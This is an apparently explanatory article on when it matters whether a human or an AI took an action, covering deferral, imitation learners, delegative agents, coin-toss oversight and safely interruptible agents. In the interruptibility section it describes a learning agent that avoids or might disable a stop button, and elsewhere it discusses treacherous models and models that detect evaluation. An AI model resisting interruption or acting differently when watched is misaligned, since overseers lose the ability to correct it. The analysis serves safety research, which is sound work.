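# When it matters whether a human or an AI took the action: hidden assumptions in deferral, monitoring and intervention

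## What it means for an action's effects not to depend on who took it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems often share decisions with people. For example, a program may answer a company's routine messages while staff answer the rest. In deferral, the AI passes a decision to a human, as when a customer-service program hands a complaint it cannot classify to a member of staff. In intervention, a supervisor replaces or stops the AI's action, as when a driver grabs the wheel of a self-driving car. In monitoring, a person or a second AI model reviews actions and rates or flags them, as when a team leader reads a sample of yesterday's automated replies.

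*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment conducted in August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. An AI system answered standardised enquiries while a human worker could watch through a dedicated interface. A monitoring algorithm passed the chat to the worker when the enquiry exceeded the AI's abilities or the customer grew frustrated, and workers could also take over on their own judgement. Of the 11,069 chats that the AI handled under supervision, it finished 35% alone. A worker took over part-way through the other 65%, so those transcripts contain actions chosen by both the AI and a person.

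*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sorts arrangements between humans and automated systems by the human's causal role. A human is a "gate" if the system produces no decision without their contribution, and a "switch" if they can redirect a system that otherwise runs by itself. In the paper's example, a car needs the driver to confirm each lane change but picks its own routes unless the driver objects. The driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for routes. In what follows, the actor is the party, human or AI, that chose the action. If the car picks the moment to change lanes and the driver confirms, the car is the actor, although a motorist behind it would probably credit the driver.

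Anyone who trains or grades an AI on a record that mixes human and AI actions usually assumes that the same action has the same effects whoever took it. The assumption is easy to miss because it is often harmless. A thermostat, for example, responds to the setting on its dial regardless of who turned it. But a customer may accept a refund from a person and refuse the same refund from a machine.

### Policies, data and do(a)

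Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns which actions lead to good results. The program, called the agent, observes its environment, acts, and observes what happens next. A reward is a number that scores the result, for instance 1 if a customer accepts an offer and 0 otherwise. A state describes the present situation and contains everything relevant to what happens next. When no short description can contain all of that, theorists use the whole history of observations and actions. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed.

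Data are on-policy when they come from the policy being trained, and off-policy when they come from another policy. For a customer-service AI, its own chats are on-policy and the transcripts of human staff are off-policy. Companies have many of these transcripts, which makes them attractive for training, but they help only to the extent that what happens after a human offers a refund helps predict what will happen when the AI offers one.

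Seeing an action is also different from doing it. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, write P(y | x) for the probability of an outcome y among cases where someone observed x, and P(y | do(x)) for its probability when an agent sets x from outside. Their example of doing is a driver who asks whether braking hard will avoid an accident. Accident records could easily mislead that driver, because people brake hard when a crash is already close, so crashes may be common among cases of hard braking even if the braking prevents many of them. Causal theorists also call the operation do(a) an intervention, but here "intervention" refers only to what a supervisor does.

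### The definition of causal neutrality

An environment is causally neutral if, for every history and every action open to both actors,

P(next observation | history, action, human) = P(next observation | history, action, AI).

Once the history and the action are fixed, knowing who acted does not improve a prediction of what happens next. This equality fails when there is an actor effect, which is a difference in outcome between the same action taken by a human and by an AI in the same situation.

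The notation has a precedent in Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, who attach to every time step a marker for whether the human or the AI picked the action. The log of these markers is the query record, and their strongest guarantees require a "fair" environment, one whose responses do not depend on any part of it. (Research on interruptible agents uses "neutral" in another sense, for a learning rule that does not depend on whether a supervisor interrupted.)

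Fairness is slightly stronger than the equation above. If the history records who took each earlier action, the equation can hold at every step even though who acted in the past still affects the outcome. For example, a customer might respond the same way to today's offer whether a human or a machine sends it, but more coldly to both because a machine handled last week's complaint. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar in telephone calls to late-paying customers of a Chinese online lender. An AI called one group from the second to the fifth day after the due date, and humans took over on the sixth. Humans made every call to the other group. A year later, the group first called by the AI was still behind on repayment by 0.7 percentage points of the overdue amount, and its members were also more likely to pay later instalments late.

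Statisticians studying medical and social treatments formulated a similar condition decades ago, called the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). It requires a person's outcome under a treatment to be the same "no matter what mechanism is used to assign treatment", in Donald Rubin's wording, quoted in *Regression and Causality* (2020). Schwartz, Gatto and Campbell (2012), in *Extending the sufficient component cause model*, trace violations to unrecognised "versions of treatment", where researchers use one name for several things that work differently. They add that every study violates this part of the assumption to some extent. The useful question about causal neutrality is therefore usually whether the actor effect is large enough to change a decision.

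### Who can tell, and how

The mathematics treats everything outside the agent as "environment", but in practice it helps to distinguish three things that can break neutrality. The first is the technical environment, as when a website serves one page to a person's browser and another to a software agent. The second is the people involved, such as customers, patients or the experts to whom an AI defers, who may respond differently depending on who acted. The third is the model itself. A language model may continue a conversation differently if it detects that somebody else wrote the earlier turns attributed to it.

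None of these parties can react to who acted unless information about the actor reaches them. The most direct sources are labels and logs, such as a signature under a message or a field in a database. Parties may also remember the actor from earlier contacts. Style can reveal the actor too. The lender's AI spoke in a synthetic voice that, as Choi and colleagues note, borrowers could easily recognise as not human. So can timing, since the lender's human callers reached many borrowers in a half-hour burst of automatic dialling at nine in the morning, while the AI spread its calls more evenly over the day.

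People respond to what the channel leads them to believe about who acted, and that belief can be wrong. A false signature can therefore create or remove an actor effect even when the actor stays the same. Not every true label matters, either. In the experiment behind *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people who learned that a campaign's chatbot was there to persuade them were less persuaded and thought worse of the campaign. Telling people only that they were talking to an AI did not hurt the campaign in this way.

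The size of an actor effect also depends on how precisely the action is defined. If the action is "telephone the borrower", any difference in wording between human and AI callers counts towards the actor effect. If the action is reading an exact script at an exact hour, the wording is the same for both, and the effect can come only from the voice, the label and the borrower's memory. A reported gap between humans and AI is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers held fixed.

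### Selection effects, and knowing that one is watched

Humans and AIs rarely face the same cases. Designers give the AI the routine ones, and deferral by its nature sends the difficult ones to people. The resulting difference in outcomes is a selection effect, and it would arise even if nobody could tell the actors apart. The gap in a raw record is the sum of two parts:

observed gap = actor effect on the cases that humans handled + (AI's expected success on the humans' cases − AI's success on its own cases).

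The bracketed expression is the selection effect. Meijerink, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes*, likewise distinguish two conditions. Consistency links a patient's observed outcome to the treatment as the researchers defined it. Ignorability concerns which patients received the treatment. It fails, for example, if clinicians choose patients based on reported quality of life, and this predicts the outcome but is left out of the statistical model.

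The debt-collection data are an unusually clear example of selection. The lender gave nearly all small debts to the AI by rule, so a plain comparison of AI and human callers would have compared small debts with large ones. Choi and colleagues avoided this by using a random tenth of the larger debts, half of which went to the AI first. By the fifth day, the AI group had repaid 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount than the human group. The lender then improved its AI. The improved AI collected 3 points more by the fifth day, and the human callers who took over on the sixth day collected 3 points less. They collected less because the AI had already collected from the easier borrowers, not because they had become worse at their job.

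Random assignment removes selection, but the 12-point difference still combines the borrower's reaction to a machine with other differences in how the humans and the AI collected debts. On the first day of contact, the humans made 29% more calls than the AI. Among first answered calls, the AI was 18 points less likely to obtain payment the same day, but even in that comparison the human conversations ran longer and the human callers did not follow the AI's script.

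Only 5.8% of all Taobao chats were standardised enough for the AI, so Wang and colleagues matched each chat that the AI took on with a similar one that a human had handled from start to finish. When the AI finished a chat alone, customers came back with the same problem about as often as in the matched chats, but they rated the service 0.858 points lower on a five-point scale. The researchers attribute the drop to the AI's style of communication. Nobody knows in advance which chats the AI will finish alone, so this comparison sets AI chats that went smoothly enough to need no rescue against human chats that had passed no such filter. If anything, that makes the AI look better. The same service can therefore look neutral when measured by repeat contacts but far from neutral when measured by ratings.

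Another confusion is about what a model can detect about its overseers. Language models can often tell a test from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probe separated test prompts from deployment prompts in every model, with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is less clear whether the distinction changes how models behave. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews studies in which the effects differ in size and even direction between models. One of those studies found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

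A change in behavior caused by awareness of being observed differs from an actor effect, which depends on who acted. In *agent-risk* (2026), researchers told an agent in its prompt that an oversight gate was in place. The agent then aborted more often than logs from unannounced runs had predicted for the same tasks. When the prompt did not mention the gate, the abort rate did not depart from the prediction in this way. The same agent chose the actions in both conditions, so the change cannot be an actor effect. To find an actor effect, an experimenter has to keep the observation constant and vary who chooses the actions.

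### A refund offer, worked through

An invented example shows what an actor effect does to a learning program. An online shop responds to complaints about late parcels by offering either a refund or a replacement. An offer succeeds if the customer accepts it and does not complain again. The shop randomly assigns each complaint to a staff member or an AI, so there is no selection effect. Its log contains 10,000 refund offers.

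| Sender of the refund offer | Offers | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3,000 | 2,400 | 80% |
| AI | 7,000 | 4,200 | 60% |
| Both together | 10,000 | 6,600 | 66% |

A replacement succeeds 63% of the time, whoever offers it. A learning program that ignores who offers the refund estimates its success rate as 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 60% = 66%. This is higher than 63%, so the program chooses refunds. The shop then lets the AI handle every complaint alone. Refunds now succeed 60% of the time, so the shop satisfies 600 of every 1,000 customers, whereas replacements would have satisfied 630.

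With a bigger log, the estimate would still be about 66%, only more precise. The pooled estimate equals 60% plus 20 percentage points times the human share of offers, so the program makes the wrong choice whenever humans sent more than 15% of them. Experience after deployment corrects the mistake slowly. If the program keeps averaging over its whole log, the AI must send another 10,000 refund offers before the estimate falls to 63%, and about 300 fewer customers will be satisfied than if it had offered replacements.

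Choosing the offers at random would not help either. Suppose the shop tossed a coin between refund and replacement for every complaint, so that the data measured the effect of do(refund). If staff still sent 30% of the offers, the estimated success rate would again be 66%, because do(refund) covers both refunds from a person and refunds from a machine. Schwartz and colleagues describe the same problem with cycling. Researchers randomly assign people to ride 30 miles a week but do not notice that some rides are hilly and others flat. The estimated effect on weight then depends on the mix of hilly and flat rides in the study. Schwartz and colleagues' remedy is to represent the versions separately. For the shop, that means keeping one success rate per sender and using the AI's 60% when the AI will act alone.

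The separate success rates for humans and the AI reveal the actor effect here only because complaints were assigned at random. Suppose that a human's refund offer succeeds in 90% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones, and the AI's in 70% and 30%. If three quarters of each sender's cases are easy, the overall rates are 80% and 60%, as in the log. If the shop instead routes cases by difficulty, so that three quarters of the humans' cases are hard and three quarters of the AI's are easy, both succeed 60% of the time. The actor effect is still 20 points for both easy and hard cases, but a selection effect of minus 20 points cancels it in the overall rates. An analyst who concluded from the equal rates that the shop's customers were neutral would be wrong.

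### The same error in an evaluation

An evaluation can go wrong in the same way without any learning. Suppose the shop's 20-point gap comes entirely from the name under the message. Before giving the AI more responsibility, the shop runs a trial in which the AI chooses and writes every offer, and a member of staff signs it. Refunds succeed 80% of the time, and the shop credits the AI with that result. When the AI later signs its own messages, the rate falls to 60%. Splitting the trial's log by actor would not have exposed the problem, because the AI was the actor throughout. The shop also needed to record who customers thought they were dealing with.

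Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, measured the effect of who wrote a message separately from the effect of who patients were told wrote it. They showed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System replies to invented patient messages. Some replies came from doctors and some from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. Whoever the real author was, a reply could appear with a note naming the doctor as the writer, a note naming an AI, or no note. On a five-point satisfaction scale, patients rated the AI's replies 0.30 points higher than the doctors'. They rated replies 0.13 points lower when the note named an AI than when it named the doctor, regardless of who had written them.

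Replies without a note scored about the same as those with the doctor's name, which suggests that patients assumed a human had written them. A hospital that tested unlabelled AI drafts would therefore have measured both the quality of the AI's writing and the benefit of that assumption. In this study the benefit was only 0.09 points over an AI label, less than the patients' preference for the AI's text, so a hospital would have chosen the same kind of reply with or without the label. In the shop, the name added 20 points and the alternative was only 3 points away, so the label would have changed the decision.

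## Learners that pass some decisions to a human: guarantees that need a neutral environment

The online shop assigned each complaint to a staff member or the AI at random. Many learning systems make that choice themselves, acting when the data leave little doubt and asking a human otherwise. Theorists study this arrangement because it allows guarantees where mistakes are permanent. Most guarantees in reinforcement learning require the agent to try everything, which would be dangerous for a surgical robot. Cohen and colleagues give the more ordinary example of a sales representative who emails potential clients. Nobody can restart a relationship with a client, and no simulation can anticipate everything a client might want.

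Such guarantees often compare what happens when a human makes every decision with what happens when a machine makes most of them. If clients can tell whether a human or a machine wrote to them, the outcomes can differ even when every message is identical.

### How the imitator decides when to ask

The learner that Cohen and colleagues designed imitates a human, whom they call the demonstrator. At each step t, somebody chooses an action a_t and the environment returns an observation o_t. The marker q_t in the query record is 1 if the human chose the action and 0 if the imitator did. The environment is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation,

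μ(o_t | h_<t, q_t, a_t),

where h_<t is everything that happened before step t, including the earlier markers. By default, then, the environment may respond to who is acting now and to the whole query record.

The imitator starts with a list of candidate models of the human's policy and gives each a prior weight w(π). The list can be infinite, but the true policy has to be on it. Each time the human acts, the imitator multiplies every model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that action, and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1:

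w(π | h_<t) ∝ w(π) × the product of π(a_k | h_<k) over all earlier steps k with q_k = 1.

The imitator's own actions leave the weights unchanged, because they are no evidence about the human.

Next, the imitator ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all the models ranked above it. The designers choose α, and a smaller α keeps more models. For each possible action, the imitator finds the lowest probability that any kept model gives it, and takes the action itself with that probability. These minimums usually add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, θ, the imitator asks the human to choose.

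Suppose that four models have weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, and α is 0.1. The imitator keeps the first two models. It drops the third because 0.08 is less than a tenth of 0.98, the combined weight of the first three, and drops the fourth because 0.02 is less than a tenth of the total weight of 1. The first model predicts that the human will offer a refund with probability 0.7 and a replacement with probability 0.3. The second gives each offer a probability of 0.5. The lower of the two predictions is 0.5 for a refund and 0.3 for a replacement. These add up to 0.8, so the imitator asks the human with the remaining probability of 0.2.

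If the top model is right, the customer receives a replacement offer with total probability 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.36, which is 1.2 times the human's 0.3. In general, as long as the true model is among those kept, no action is more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be if the human chose.

### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues tried the method on an invented travel agency. A human recommends restaurants to three fussy clients by answering four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each of the 12 pairs of client and question, she answers yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3^12 = 531,441 possible models of her. A client quits if the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of tastes as under the client's own.

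In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help 487 times on average, give or take 53, and no client ever quit. Clients want a recommendation in three steps out of eight, so the imitator asked about roughly 4% of the requests. At step 1,000 of one run, the human would have given a particular set of answers with probability 0.22. The models that the imitator still kept assigned those answers probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, and the imitator cautiously used the lowest, 0.11.

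These clients judge the recommendations and do not care who made them. The simulation therefore could not have revealed an actor effect.

### What holds without fairness, and what needs it

In this notation, an environment is fair if μ(o_t | h_<t, q_t, a_t) does not depend on any marker q_k with k ≤ t. Cohen and colleagues also require the human to be fair, meaning that the human's choice must not depend on the earlier markers. An employee is fair in this sense if she writes more warmly because the last message was curt, but not if she does so because she knows that the AI wrote that message.

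Three of their theorems hold even if neither the environment nor the human is fair:

- **Limited querying.** The expected sum of θ³ over all time is finite, at most |A| α^−3 (24/w + 12), where |A| is the number of possible actions and w is the prior weight of the true model. The probability of asking therefore falls towards zero.
- **Top models contain the truth.** With probability at least 1 − α/w, the imitator never drops the true model.
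- **Predictive convergence.** As long as the imitator keeps the true model, the probabilities with which it chooses actions itself approach the human's.

These results still hold in an unfair environment because the candidate models differ only in how they describe the human. The environment is the same for all of them, so its responses cancel out when the imitator compares models, however oddly clients treat machines.

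The other two theorems concern the course of events, and both need fairness. The KL bound limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the probability distribution of actions and observations under the imitator differs from the distribution under the human. Over t steps the divergence grows no faster than t^(2/3), so the average per step approaches zero. The preservation of unlikeliness theorem limits the probability of a bad event under the imitator if the event would have been very unlikely under the human.

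The probability of a sequence of actions and responses is a product with two factors for each step: the probability of the action and the probability of the environment's response. Cohen and colleagues compare the imitator with the human by dividing the imitator's product by the human's. The response factors are identical in a fair environment, so they cancel, and each remaining factor is at most 1 + θ. If the environment is unfair, the response factors stay in the ratio, which has no upper limit when a response never follows the human's message but sometimes follows the same message from the imitator.

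Even with fairness, the bound on bad events is very loose. With two possible actions, α = 0.001 and a prior weight of one half on the truth, the bound for a single step drops below 1 only for events whose probability under the human is less than about 10^−2,140, so in practice the theorem protects only against things the human would never cause.

The limit on queries is loose too. The sum of the cubed query probabilities would stay finite even if the imitator asked with probability 1/√t at step t, or about 2,000 times in a million steps. In the discussion below *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen's announcement of the paper, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a harder case. One of N models of the human is right, and the learner faces N dangerous decisions. On one of these decisions, unknown in advance, all the wrong models give the same disastrous answer.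 On each of the others, a single wrong model differs from the rest. The learner cannot safely skip any query, so the number of queries grows like 1/w.

Cohen agreed and added that the bound in the paper is worse than that. But he thought such a collection of models was far-fetched, since real observations would quickly rule out many of them. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied with a sketch for humans who always act predictably. If treacherous models have total prior weight at most ε and the truth has at least δ, about log(1/ε) + ε/δ queries suffice. Christiano accepted this number of queries but thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ is 2^100 or more.

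### The client who leaves

An invented example shows what can happen without fairness. Every Monday, a human sends a client the same progress note, whatever has happened before. The imitator begins with two equally weighted models of the human. In the true model, the human always sends the usual note, while in the false one, the human sends it half the time and a different note the other half. α is again 0.001.

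On the first Monday, the lower of the two probabilities is one half for the usual note and zero for the different one. The imitator therefore sends the usual note itself with probability one half and otherwise asks the human. Each time the human writes, the odds in favour of the true model double. After the human has written ten notes, the odds reach 1,024 to 1. The imitator then drops the false model and never asks again, and it sends no wrong notes at any stage.

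The client reads the footer, which names the author. The client welcomes notes from the human but leaves for good after the first note from the imitator. The client is still there after ten Mondays only if the imitator asked for help on all ten, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. In that case, the imitator writes the eleventh note and the client leaves.

| Result | Needs fairness? | What happens with this client |
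|---|---|---|
| Limited querying | No | The imitator asks ten times in all |
| Top models contain the truth | No | The imitator never drops the true model |
| Predictive convergence | No | The probability that the imitator sends the usual note itself rises from one half to 1 |
| KL bound | Yes | The divergence is infinite from the first Monday |
| Preservation of unlikeliness | Yes | The client leaves with probability 0 under the human and 1 under the imitator |

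Real clients are less abrupt, but even weak reactions add up. If each note from the imitator has a 1% chance of driving the client away, there is a 95% chance that the client leaves within 300 such notes. Successful learning makes this worse, because an imitator that knows the human well asks the human less often and writes more notes itself. It also can't learn from the client's departure, because the relative weights of its models depend only on what the human chose.

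Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation. They write that if an environment treats identical actions differently depending on who selected them, "it's unclear what imitation accomplishes". That seems right for a client who objects to machines as such. But if a client leaves with probability 1%, a company might still want the imitator, and would want to know how much it could lose by using it.

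### An advisor who vouches for actions

The agent in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) maximises a reward, whereas an imitator aims only to match the human. The agent uses a human advisor mainly to avoid traps, which are states that spoil all later rewards. Kosoy measures success by regret, the expected reward the agent loses compared with the best possible policy.

In each round, the agent either acts directly or delegates. If it delegates, the advisor chooses an action, and Kosoy stipulates that this has the same effect as if the agent had chosen it. The transition kernel T gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. Write υ(c | s) for the probability that the advisor chooses action c in state s. The two branches are then:

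- direct: the agent chooses a, and the next state is t with probability T(t | s, a);
- delegated: the advisor chooses c and the next state is t with probability υ(c | s) × T(t | s, c).

The same T appears in both, so causal neutrality is part of Kosoy's definition of the environment. The advisor's choice also depends only on the state, which rules out an advisor who reacts to being consulted.

Kosoy calls an advisor sane if they never take an action that leads into a trap and, in every state, have at least a small probability of taking an action that is best in the long run. The agent considers a finite list of hypotheses, each of which combines a kernel with a policy for the advisor. It draws one hypothesis at random according to their current probabilities and follows the best policy under it for a while. Before each action, the agent checks whether the advisor would never take that action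 under any hypothesis that remains plausible, and delegates to the advisor if there is even one such hypothesis. It thus infers that an action is safe if the advisor might take it.

For an agent that plans over H steps, Kosoy proves that regret (lost reward) grows at most like H^(3/4) and the number of delegations at most like H^(1/4). Planning over 16 times as many steps therefore multiplies the bound on regret by 8 and the bound on delegations by 2.

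Now let the kernel be T_human for delegated actions and T_AI for direct ones. Suppose an angry customer calms down when the advisor offers a refund but closes the account when the agent does. The advisor is still sane, because a refund from the advisor is safe. After enough delegated rounds, every remaining hypothesis allows that the advisor might offer one. The agent then offers a refund itself and enters a trap, where it earns nothing from then on, while a policy of always delegating refunds would have kept earning. The loss grows in proportion to H, so the H^(3/4) bound no longer holds.

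Unlike the imitator, Kosoy's agent updates its hypotheses based on what the environment does, but this may not help, since the customer has already gone by the time the agent sees the closed account. And if every hypothesis gave the closed account a probability of zero, Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero, and Kosoy leaves the algorithm's behavior in that case arbitrary.

Putting separate kernels into the hypotheses would solve only part of the problem. Delegated rounds would then be evidence about T_human alone, and the agent would have to learn about T_AI by acting, which it cannot safely do near a trap. One solution is to require the advisor to take only actions that are also safe when the machine takes them, but an advisor could do this only by knowing how customers treat machines. Kosoy's original requirements for the advisor were already demanding. In an earlier post, *Delegative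 Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, Kosoy allowed for "corrupt" states in which the advisor and the reward signal both become unreliable, and still called the requirement unrealistic for humans in the real world.

Imitation learning research sometimes gives the parties separate transition kernels. *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics* (2021) describes an imitator whose available actions and transition probabilities may differ from those of its demonstrators. The method discards the demonstrators' actions and learns a score for how likely the imitator is to be able to reproduce each demonstration. To learn the score, the imitator has to gather experience in its own environment, which is acceptable only where it can recover from any mistake.

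### Newer schemes keep the assumption

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) removes a different restriction. Kosoy's environments have finitely many states, so an agent can eventually ask about each of them. This paper allows infinitely many, and its agent asks a human mentor when the present state is too far from every earlier state in which the mentor recommended the action it is considering. Both regret and the number of queries grow more slowly than the number of steps T, though sometimes only slightly. The bound on queries grows like T^(3/4) when states are described by one number and like T^(21/22) when they are described by ten. For a million steps, ignoring constants, those bounds are about 32,000 and 530,000 queries.

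In Plaut and colleagues' scheme, the mentor names an action and the agent carries it out. The mentor has made the decision, but a client who looks only at who sent the message always sees the machine. Clients' reactions to the sender therefore cannot mislead the agent about the results of its own messages, as they could in Kosoy's scheme. They can still distort regret, which compares the agent's reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state. If clients tolerate the mentor and dislike the machine, the agent falls short even when it chooses perfectly. The proof excludes this by assuming that the next state depends only on the present state and the action.

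*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) goes further and uses a history of actions, observations and rewards with no marker for who acted. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a reward as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore expects little gain from anything unfamiliar and allows for a large loss. When the value it predicts falls to −1 or below, a mentor, who may be a human or a trusted AI, takes over. Mentors also take over at random to show the agent what else is possible. The probability that such a takeover starts at step t is t^(−1/3), which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, if L is large enough, the agent never brings about an event that a short program can recognise unless a mentor has already done so.

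This protection does not cover the departing client. The first note that the machine writes without help is a new event for the client, but if the note is identical to the human's, nothing in the agent's history marks it as new. The designers could make the signature part of the action, so that a note signed by the AI counts as a different action from one signed by a human. But if no mentor ever signs as an AI, then with L large enough the agent never will either, so it would have to sign as a human or leave every note to a mentor.

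Ebtekar and Cohen point out a related difficulty. Their guarantee assumes that the mentors never cause the bad event, but each mentor has to start from the situation left by the agent and the other mentors. A human who would never have lost this client when working alone may be unable to keep the client after the machine has given offence.

### Asking a human on the toss of a coin

Learners that ask when they are unsure send the human an unusual selection of cases. Christiano has suggested an arrangement that avoids this selection effect, called a human in the counterfactual loop. Each time an autonomous system needs human feedback on a decision, it tosses a coin that lands heads with a probability of, say, 0.001%. It consults a human only if the coin lands heads, and the human may answer long after the decision. Whatever the result, the system bases its decision partly on a prediction of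 what the human would say if the coin landed heads.

The cases are selected by a coin toss, so the human's answers are representative of all cases, provided that the system cannot predict the toss. The arrangement also takes little human time, since machines that together make half a million decisions a day would consult a human about five times. Christiano would not reduce the probability of consulting a human to zero, because the predictor needs some data and the human needs some practice.

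Christiano argues that, with a strong predictor, any failure of the system comes from either a wrong prediction or a mistake that a human overseer would also have made. This assumes that people judge a case after the coin lands heads as they would in ordinary supervision. Random selection cannot guarantee that, because the person consulted knows the coin landed heads.

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, raised this worry about some related proposals of his own, in which an AI reasons about a world where a very improbable event has happened. In one example, a signal to switch on the AI fails to get through. People who saw this might conclude that all their models of the world were wrong and start to behave erratically, or they might feel embarrassed and switch the AI on by hand. In either case, the AI would be basing its decisions on a world in which people do not behave normally.

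How much the worry applies to Christiano's coin depends on how often a given person is consulted. Someone who answers five queries a day has no reason to find another one unusual. But a system that makes one decision a day would consult its overseer about once in 270 years, and the overseer might well suspect a fault when it did.

Armstrong fixes this by hiding the rare event among common ones. The signal first passes through a stage that blocks it 1% of the time, and then through the stage that blocks it with probability ε. People cannot tell which stage blocked it. If ε is one in a million, only about one blocked signal in 10,000 is due to the rare event, so people sensibly assume the routine explanation. A 1% chance is also high enough for them to plan what to do, and for the designers to arrange in advance that nobody just tries again. The AI still reasons only about the rare event. However,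 the AI fails to start in 1% of cases, and the method doesn't help if the rare event is itself dangerous.

The people involved can know the whole design in advance, as long as nobody tells them which stage blocked the signal. A similar disguise might work for the coin if the overseer also received routine practice cases that looked the same as real consultations.

Armstrong's disguise would work less well on the client. The company could remove the name from the footer and announce that either a person or an AI may write each note. At first, each would write about half of the notes, and the client could only guess which had written a given one. But once the human has written ten notes, the imitator writes all the rest, and a client who knows how the system works can infer the author from the date. Armstrong's disguise lasts because routine failures always far outnumber the rare one, whereas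 here the human writes notes less often as the imitator learns.

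## Agents that a supervisor can interrupt or override

Unlike the learners in the previous section, which decided when to involve a human, a machine with an emergency stop can be interrupted when its supervisor chooses, even while it is earning a reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) begins with a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time. When it rains on the robot, a human shuts it down and carries it indoors, and it earns nothing. An attempt to fetch a box earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 on average, even before counting the unrewarded step of going out. Sorting earns more, so the robot learns to stay inside.

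The designers wanted the robot to fetch boxes and to let people stop it when necessary, but its learning rule treated their interventions as a fixed feature of the warehouse, like the distance to the door. A more capable agent might learn to disable the stop button. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns the policy that would be best without further interruptions, however often people have interrupted it before.

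### An interruption as a temporary change of policy

Orseau and Armstrong's idea is to treat an interruption as a change in the agent's policy and leave the environment as it was. An interruption scheme has three parts. The function I(h) gives the probability that an interruption should start after history h, for instance because someone has pressed a red button. The interruption policy π_INT chooses the agent's actions during the interruption, for example "stop moving". The number θ_t is the probability that the agent obeys at step t. The interruption operator combines these with the agent's own policy π:

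INT^θ(π)(a | h) = θ_t I(h) π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ_t I(h)) π(a | h).

To an onlooker, the agent seems to have chosen to stop.

The probability of obeying an interruption, θ_t, has to start below 1 but can approach 1 as the agent learns. If a supervisor always stopped the agent in some situation, the agent could never find out what is worth doing there. One schedule that satisfies the proofs is θ_t = 1 − 1/log t, under which the agent would still ignore about 7% of interruptions at step one million. That is a high failure rate for an emergency stop, and Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ_t could grow faster. The slow schedule guards against the worst case, in which someone tries to interrupt the agent at every step.

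### Why Q-learning ignores interruptions and Sarsa does not

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning algorithms. Both keep a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the total future reward after action a in state s. A discount factor γ, below 1, makes later rewards count for less. After each step, the algorithm moves one entry a fraction α of the way towards a new estimate, based on the reward r and the next state s′:

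- Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′)]
- Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)], where a′ is the action that actually comes next.

Q-learning thus assumes that the best known action will follow. Sarsa uses the action that does follow, even if a human forced it.

In Orseau and Armstrong's smallest example, the discount factor γ is 0.5. The agent can stay in a safe state and get a reward of 0.9 per step, or enter a second state and get 1 per step. Without interruptions, these options are worth 1.8 and 2. Half the time, however, a supervisor forces the agent in the second state to take an action that gives no reward. The best action there is worth 2, and the forced one is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. Q-learning uses the value of the best action, so it still values entering the second state at 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Sarsa averages over the best and forced actions,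 so it values entering at 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75 at most. Staying is worth 1.8, so the Sarsa agent stays in the safe state, just as the robot stays indoors.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible if there are finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and it keeps trying every action. They also modify Sarsa to make it safely interruptible, by drawing the next action used in its update, a′, from the agent's own policy, even when the supervisor forces a different action. Both methods work without a record of whether the agent or the supervisor chose each action.

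Ignoring interruptions is not always desirable. If people switch a robot off at two o'clock every night, it should put down its load beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that such scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

### The robot that a human carries indoors

Q-learning doesn't account for future interruptions, but it still learns from interrupted steps. If a human makes a car brake, the algorithm updates its value for braking based on what happens next. That update is sound only if braking has the same result when the car brakes by itself. Orseau and Armstrong build this assumption into their notation, writing the probability of the next observation as μ(o_t | h_<t, a_t). They leave out the marker for who acted that Cohen and colleagues included, so they don't need a separate fairness condition for causal neutrality.

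The warehouse robot does not fit this notation. It could shut itself down, but none of its own actions would have the effect of a human picking it up and carrying it inside. Suppose the log records the action "stop" in the state "outside", followed by the state "inside". Then

P(inside | outside, stop, human) = 1, but P(inside | outside, stop, robot) = 0.

No actor effect could be larger.

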